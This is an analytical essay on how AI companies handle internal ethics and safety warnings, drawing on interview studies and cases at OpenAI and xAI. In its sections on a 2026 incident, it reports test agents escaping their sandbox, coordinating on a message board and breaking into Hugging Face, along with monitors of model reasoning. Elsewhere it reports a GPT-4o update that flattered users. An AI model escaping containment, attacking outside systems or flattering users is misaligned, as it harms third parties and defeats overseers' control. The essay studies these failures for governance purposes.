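In 2019, some AI companies had almost no ethics procedures to study. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation but that their development practices didn't take it into account. The word "ethics" may have made the gap between their views and their practices look wider than it was. One respondent avoided the word because everyone understood it differently, and three of the five companies had taken clear steps to help developers understand what their systems were doing.

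Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven of them volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. The interviewees most commonly described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as terrible press coverage.

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from 2023 onwards described more specialist jobs, routine fairness tests, mandatory checklists and internal audits. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Many also described leaders resisting this work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

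Formal policies evidently haven't ended the conflict with deadlines. They may have made it less common, but the review can't show this because it counts papers that mention the conflict, not how often it occurs.

### Reviews that come too late

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what happens near a deadline. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They did not observe launch meetings, so their evidence about those meetings comes from participants' memories.

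Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before releasing it. A participant whom the researchers call Sam said that nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Late review also limits the possible remedies. A team that is still designing a feature can choose different data or decide not to use AI, but a week before launch it can do little more than add a filter or miss the date. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Their paper, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), found that ethics staff adapted to late review. One participant concentrated on fixes that a team could apply at the end, because product teams rarely thought about ethics earlier.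 At another company, a blocklist of terms added hurriedly before public demonstrations broke other systems.

Another participant, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company's policy had brought in a reviewer but hadn't made anyone act on the findings.

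### Measuring a problem without fixing it

Technology companies often judge their teams by a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and promote staff who improve them. An ethics review usually improves none of these metrics and may make one worse. James, an intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues, worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. When his team raised a concern, it had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He didn't think he had ever seen evidence that strong.

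Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study built fairness measures into the systems their companies used to test product changes, but one of them said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't interfere with the product team's goals, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature the company wants to sell.

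Ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that engineers sometimes asked them exactly what score a model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer. A numerical threshold in a safety framework would provide a clear answer.

### Arguments that persuade product teams

Staff who cannot order a change have to persuade someone to make it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the most effective argument was regulation. One participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. This suggests that outside enforcement can influence a company before a regulator imposes any penalty, because it gives staff an argument managers accept.

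The participants also presented ethical problems as product defects. A chatbot that invents facts is unreliable as well as potentially harmful, so its makers have a commercial reason to improve it. Kate, a participant in Ali and colleagues' study, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

Fear of bad publicity can also help ethics staff. Rakova and colleagues heard that staff would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. Ethics staff in the 2023 interviews gained unusual power over products during elections or after a public scandal. This power was temporary, but one engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content led to a broader project.

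These arguments work by appealing to the company's interests, so they fail when a problem doesn't affect those interests. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a fix would clearly harm the product and there was no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Work on problems that affected few users was also hard to justify. The same could be true of work on a catastrophic risk that would mostly harm outsiders.

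Relying on the law can also narrow the work. Some participants complained that legal compliance had taken time away from other concerns, such as explaining to users how a system worked. In Vakkuri and colleagues' study, the respondent from a healthcare company said staff thought even less about ethical questions because strict regulations took care of them.

### Relying on a sympathetic manager

Even when ethics staff make a good argument, they need someone with authority to accept it. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Staff compensated by building personal relationships. Dave, who worked on user safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Staff put more effort into teams that cared and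 sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so two products at the same company could receive very different scrutiny under the same principles.

These relationships were easy to lose because technology companies often reorganise their teams. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. In the 2023 interviews, executives who supported ethics work helped push fixes through over product leaders' objections, but several participants lost their jobs in layoffs. One said that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight".

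Staff should depend less on finding an ally if they have a written right to take a concern to a named senior person. That right would still work after a reorganisation, provided the company filled the named role again.

### The cost of objecting

When a policy doesn't say who must act on a problem, the person who found it has to press for action at their own risk. Some of the volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study risked their careers by investigating bias in models that were headed for release. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after such an investigation. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to have to become the whistleblower if a serious problem appeared around a launch, and he saw no protections for whistleblowers.

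*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness concerns at institutions focused on fast development. Exhausted staff may eventually stop raising concerns.

Research on whistleblowers in other industries suggests what discourages people from reporting concerns. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each present in between 40% and 80% of cases. Reporting harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of cases. But everyone in these cases eventually reported, so the cases can't show how many people with similar fears stayed silent.

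### Policies that helped

A few participants in Ali and colleagues' study worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of product development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Participants who described this process mostly liked it, and said it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. The process addressed two of the obstacles above, because it began early and didn't depend on a product manager's goodwill.

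Ahlawat and colleagues found something similar at companies with established release procedures. Product teams had to submit test results and risk assessments, and they thought about harms in advance because they expected a review. Senior leaders questioned the documents, for example by pointing out data the team might have cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and schedule less urgent ones for later.

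These procedures gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, but product teams usually still made the final decision. The participant who had been told that their findings didn't matter also described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, so the review probably made the product somewhat safer.

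Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at several levels of an organisation a veto. The idea came from a workshop where they discussed their early findings with people interested in responsible AI, not from seeing a veto work. A veto would directly address the lack of authority, though a junior employee might still be afraid to use it.

### Staff at frontier developers

It is unclear how well these findings apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Their testers may have more influence than the ethics staff in earlier studies, since safety is part of what companies like Anthropic claim to offer, but they may also have more to lose by speaking up. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that staff might withhold information from outside reviewers because a launch or a rise in the company's value rewards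 everyone there. They might also worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. This prediction is based on incentives and doesn't show how often staff withhold information.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, reports that competitive pressure limited escalation at four organisations that all had governance frameworks. None of them openly dismissed responsible AI principles. These findings match the earlier interviews, but four cases can't establish that competition was the cause or how common the pattern is.

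None of this shows whether a tester at OpenAI or Anthropic knows and trusts the company's reporting channels. A company could survey its staff anonymously, asking whether they can name the person to contact, whether they have ever kept a concern to themselves, and what happened to the last concern they raised. The answers would be most useful if published with the response rate, because employees who distrust the channels may also distrust the survey and skip it.

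### Discontented volunteers and absent executives

People who agree to these interviews may be unusually unhappy with their employers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and all three of the larger interview studies found some participants through recommendations from people who may have suggested others with similar views. However, many of the people who declined to speak to Ali and colleagues cited confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns. If the most frightened staff stayed away, the interviews could understate the problem.

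Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a less bleak picture in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a survey that didn't recruit people for their interest in ethics. They questioned 217 software practitioners through a paid research platform. The 123 who said their employer's software had ethical issues answered further questions about what they could do.

| Answer | Share of those who responded |
|---|---|
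| Felt that the company valued their opinions on ethical issues | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Said that giving their views rarely or never influenced the product | 27% |

Most of these people thought they had at least some influence. Those who spoke up more often also reported more influence, perhaps because speaking up works or because people speak up where managers already listen. But of the 22 people who said new features were planned mainly around release deadlines, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations.

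The survey covered all kinds of software, and about a third of its respondents lived in Africa, so the results may not apply to American AI developers. Olson and colleagues also discuss a study by Widder and colleagues (2023), which emphasised that dealing with an ethical concern often depends on an engineer's personal initiative to overcome organisational barriers. People on lower incomes may find it harder to take that initiative because they can't afford to lose their jobs.

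Researchers have rarely recorded why executives went ahead despite warnings, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study often admitted they had little insight into product teams' final decisions. A manager who rejected a recommendation might have been protecting a deadline, or might have had good reasons to think the risk was small or the proposed fix was bad. Several ethics staff believed product managers should make these decisions, and one agreed with releasing a flawed product as long as the company called it experimental.

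The few interviews with product staff suggest that not knowing about a policy may matter as much as resisting it. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team or noticed an ethical problem close to a launch. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team where they worked. Only one of the six who replied had heard of one.

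## Warnings about AI launches and tests that were overruled or missed

Interview studies usually don't name the company or product they describe. Court testimony, leaked emails and OpenAI's own admissions have revealed more detail about several disputes at OpenAI and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For each dispute, readers can ask whether a written rule covered the concern, whether anyone invoked it, who decided and what changed. The reliability of the answers depends partly on whether they come from the company, a witness under oath or an unnamed employee.

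### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI had an internal safety board to review new models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator Zvi later cited confirmation that someone at Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

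The subject came up again in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, who sat on that board, testified that before a launch in India, Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had told him the model didn't need the safety board's review. McCauley said this was wrong. Her testimony appears in a Business Insider report copied by Sarkariforms.

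Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence in a video deposition. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

These accounts may combine two events. TechCrunch refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, while the report of McCauley's testimony refers to GPT-4 Turbo, which came out about eight months later. Musk's lawyer also argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it needed none. An expert on nonprofit organisations told the court that a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra reports that he was assuming the lawyer's account was true.

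A written rule probably covered the release, since Altman would otherwise have had no reason to claim an exemption. According to Murati, he accepted that the rule existed but said it didn't apply. A company could make exemptions harder to claim by requiring its lawyers to confirm them in writing to the safety board.

Both witnesses have reasons to be critical of Altman. McCauley was on the board that fired him, and Murati now runs another AI company. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the dismissal doesn't settle who was right about the review. The testimony also concerns a missing review and doesn't show that anyone had found a danger in the model.

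### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the model before the testing began. Three people told the Post anonymously that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

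OpenAI denied the failure but did not dispute the schedule. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said one week was enough to complete the tests but the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The preparedness team had also made a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This would have made a warning much easier to act on, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date by offering a slightly worse model for a while.

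However, the plan could help only if testers found the problem within the week. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

The framework and OpenAI's testing pledge to the White House probably affected what happened. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. But the launch date set by its leaders determined how long the testing lasted. Employees objected to the pace, but OpenAI kept the date, and Held said it would allow more time in future. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. Their complaint was that the process was rushed, and no one appears to have overruled a finding that the model was dangerous.

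### A model that felt slightly off

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had some warning.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. The model generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call".

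OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A tester could therefore have cited the Model Spec to object to the model's behavior, but had no rule to cite that would delay the launch. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone raised such an objection or name the people who made the launch decision.

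Users' approval was a poor safeguard against flattery. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. It then relied on users' reactions again, this time in a trial, when it decided whether to launch. A model could do well in such a trial by flattering people, which was the flaw that testers had partly noticed.

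OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, so this is weaker evidence about commercial pressure than the GPT-4o launch a year earlier. But to hold the update, OpenAI would have had to give up a product that users liked, over a fault that the testers couldn't yet describe. The tester with a single alarming transcript would face a similar difficulty.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. That rule could have stopped the April update if OpenAI had followed it. The best evidence that the rule binds the company would be an update that did well in user trials but that OpenAI has since withheld because testers were uneasy about it.

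### Two employees ask for more monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security weaknesses. The models, working as agents that carried out tasks on their own, left the closed environment OpenAI had set up for the test and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) relays an outside investigation's finding that around 1,200 agents shared a message board and around 700 joined the attack.

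Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. New York Times reporters Frenkel, Volz and Freedman revealed the emails that September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

According to DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. They also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had either dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

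The evidence for the warning is fairly strong because the reporters saw the messages. The evidence about the reply is a little weaker because the article paraphrases it, doesn't name the executives who sent it, and relies on the employees for the claim that nothing changed. The article also gives no exact date for the emails. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, but this doesn't establish that either man wrote the reply.

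OpenAI's own findings support the substance of the employees' concern. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because during its investigation OpenAI used what it had learned from the breach to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the one available before the breach might have performed worse.

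It is also unclear whether the two employees asked to have these particular evaluations monitored. If they did, the executives turned down a measure that might have prevented the breach, though it would have required extra computing power.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI's staff noticed several signs of trouble over the following weeks. The table lists these signs and the emails in order, though where the emails fall is approximate.

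| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees warn executives about monitoring | Executives reply that testing must stay on schedule | Reported from messages and unnamed employees |
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices, but leaders handling the July outage don't know what this means | Admitted by OpenAI |
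| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to agents using the message board and let the evaluation continue | Admitted by OpenAI |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software service | The security team repairs and rebuilds the service, and testing resumes | Admitted by OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't yet know | Admitted by OpenAI |
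| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Admitted by OpenAI |
| July 19–21 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stops the tests, links them to Hugging Face and says so publicly | Admitted by OpenAI |

Two of these details come from press accounts of OpenAI's technical report. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the June alert and the decision to continue. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted the victim of the attack on July 17 without realising that its own models were responsible.

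The team noticed the activity in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Nobody has publicly explained why its knowledge didn't reach the people who later needed it. A news report carried by Fast Feed said it was unclear why employees who knew about the message board apparently hadn't told Stuckey and other executives responsible for security. When the reporter asked, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

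Staff may have grown used to models getting around their restrictions. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that an unnamed employee told TIME that models "have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.) If staff patched each escape and saw no harm from it, they could have come to see the next one as routine maintenance. This would be the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, though a single remark isn't enough to show that the team in May thought this way.

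The amount of data may also have been a problem. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A team in that position could note a strange result and move on to the next one.

The on-call staff who received the June alert knew more than the leaders who dealt with the July outage. They had worked out that agents were using a message board to move through the network, and they decided that the evaluation could continue. Sabin's account doesn't give their reasons. They may have feared disrupting important work or thought the activity was contained, so it would be unfair to count this as a warning that OpenAI overruled to keep to its schedule.

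After the July outage, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests only once the security team had removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. Keeping the tests paused for longer would probably have been easier than interrupting them in June, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. By July 8, the agents had built a new message board and regained access to the internet.

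Wells Fargo also dealt with its problem case by case, but its investigators had identified the cause, while at OpenAI different people each knew part of the explanation.

### An overruled warning and signals that nobody connected

The handling of the emails about monitoring was a different kind of failure from the activity in late May. If the Times report is right, the emails reached executives who had the authority to act on them but put the schedule first. The employees needed someone who could require monitoring despite the executives' objections, or a rule that made monitoring a condition of testing, rather than a better reporting channel.

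The team that noticed the agents' activity in May did not get this information to the leaders handling the July outage. It would have been useful to them in the three days between the rebuilding of the service and the first break-in at Hugging Face. They might have learned of it from a shared record of unusual agent behaviour, if responders had been required to check one before restarting a test. There is no evidence that commercial pressure kept the information from them, although a rushed testing programme could have left people less time to share what they saw.

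OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the breach, but neither OpenAI's summary nor the Times article mentions anyone citing it or the Preparedness Framework when the warnings came in. In August, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. The plan had presumably been less clear on these points, which were the ones that mattered in May, June and July.

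Under one of the changes, OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff didn't think it had to stop. The new default should help engineers who are unsure, because they no longer need proof that something is wrong before pausing a test.

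A rule about alerts would not have helped the two employees who emailed the executives, because they were complaining that the tests lacked monitoring. A separate OpenAI rule now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the named OpenAI models involved in the breach, during all training and evaluations that involve tool use. This resembles what the employees had reportedly wanted, but OpenAI adopted it only after the breach, when it also temporarily paused some of its training.

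### OpenAI's reply and its critics

OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. Its technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase that Metz and Stone, two Bloomberg reporters, and many others quoted. The summary that OpenAI published the same day says these signals "should have" done so, which admits a fault rather than only the possibility of a different response.

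OpenAI hasn't made a similar admission about the employees' emails, and its August summary doesn't mention them. When the Times asked about its findings, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He also said that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks that the Times published, he didn't deny that the exchange took place.

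The newspaper has sued OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, and this may have biased its coverage. The employees who spoke to it may also have been unusually dissatisfied. But the reporters saw the employees' messages, and OpenAI could challenge the account by publishing the full exchange.

OpenAI sought some outside scrutiny. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the company's statement that external advisors were helping with its review and that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI research organisations, also published an independent investigation, but it covered the models' behaviour, not how management handled the employees' emails. Investigating that would probably have required official powers like those of the House committee that investigated Boeing.

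Critics disagree about whether the breach reflected a problem specific to OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the Times that it was "in some sense" specific to the company, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training practices, but he added that other AI companies weren't much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. These incidents suggest that a company can have a similar failure even if its executives didn't dismiss the same warning. The other companies may have faced the same pressure to test quickly, but their disclosures alone don't show that.

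Outside researchers had mixed experiences when they warned OpenAI about other weaknesses. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by the Times. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats. He said his report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer. The ethics staff in the interview studies also relied on personal contacts.

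### Warnings about Grok

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, offers a comparison with a company whose written safeguards appear to have been weaker. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a new model's safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long history of warnings about the dangers of AI.

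xAI did have some safety documents by early 2026. Norman Mu, who led one of its safety teams, left that February and listed the team's achievements in a farewell post. According to a user's article on DEV Community, they included "our first official Risk Management Framework, our first model cards", which serve much the same purpose as system cards. Musk seems to have paid little attention to such documents. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted in court that he didn't know what safety cards were, although xAI issues them.

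The most specific account of an ignored warning comes from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety. He also alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject.

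Other former employees described a broader indifference to safety at xAI. One told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* repeated their accounts in February 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Both sources were anonymous and had recently left. In these remarks, they described the company's attitude but did not identify a particular warning or who rejected it.

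Musk instead said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to the claim that xAI had dissolved its safety team by saying that everyone's job was safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Spreading responsibility this way could encourage engineers to look for problems in their own work. It could also mean that no particular person had to receive an employee's warning and no one had clear authority to stop a release.

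It is unclear whether any written rule covered the employees' concerns. Kim's complaint, as Bloomberg describes it, was about the company's priorities in general, and an executive can disagree with such a complaint without breaking a specific commitment. It is also unclear whether Kim had warned about sexual images in particular, so the later scandal doesn't necessarily prove him right.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers during the Musk trial, a witness agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but TechCrunch notes that she called this her "speculative opinion". Even if she was right, the difference might not come from the companies' documents. If the former employees' description of Musk is accurate, his attitude could explain both xAI's weaker safeguards and its response to warnings. In that case, a stronger framework would have given Kim something to cite, but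 he would still have needed Musk or another senior leader to act on it.

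## When the written rule itself supported the disputed decision

In the disputes at OpenAI and xAI, it is often unclear whether anyone cited a written rule. Sometimes a company does cite one, and the rule supports a decision that critics later condemn. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the police about a ChatGPT user. The company decided that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police and made no report, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

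### The account that OpenAI banned

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees reportedly discussed the account, and some urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not contact the police because, it said, it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI described the threshold this way after the attack, and its internal rule in June 2025 may have used different words.

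Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police about the first account.

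Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, has since read significant portions of her ChatGPT history. He found discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). His description covers both accounts, so it doesn't establish how much of this OpenAI's reviewers had seen in June 2025.

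### Who rejected the referral

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school also sued on September 2. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in federal court in California. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the plaintiffs claim two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

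The September complaints added a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the safety staff. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations and public policy. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they think it is true but lack first-hand knowledge.

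Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public-relations factors played no part. In the remarks NPR published, he neither denied that reviewers had recommended a referral nor named the person who rejected it.

The two allegations have different support. The Wall Street Journal had separately reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police, and OpenAI has confirmed that it considered doing so. The only public support for the claim about global affairs is the complaints, and OpenAI denies it.

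British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province wants money for its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It also accuses OpenAI of designing an unsafe product and claims that the company could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. That last claim is hard to test because nobody can say what the police, who already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental-health contacts, would have done with a report from OpenAI.

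*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and public institutions are. On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the free speech protections of the U.S. First Amendment cover conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

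Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the dispute over location on December 17, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). She does not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments by late November. A ruling for OpenAI would establish that the law didn't require a warning, but it wouldn't settle whether the company's threshold was good.

### The case for a high threshold

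People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. Novelists write about murder, angry people exaggerate, and people in distress describe thoughts they will never act on. Sending many of these conversations to the police exposes people's private lives and may discourage them from seeking help. Kwon said OpenAI's teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy.

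Attackers are also rare, so a looser rule mostly adds harmless people. In an invented example, staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users go on to attack someone.

| Rule for a referral | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Credible | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |

Under the looser rule, the police receive reports about five more attackers and 1,895 more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on how the police respond. A chance to stop five attacks might justify phone calls from an officer trained in mental health, but armed officers arriving at nearly 1,900 homes could injure or traumatise people. The police might also start to ignore reports that are almost always wrong.

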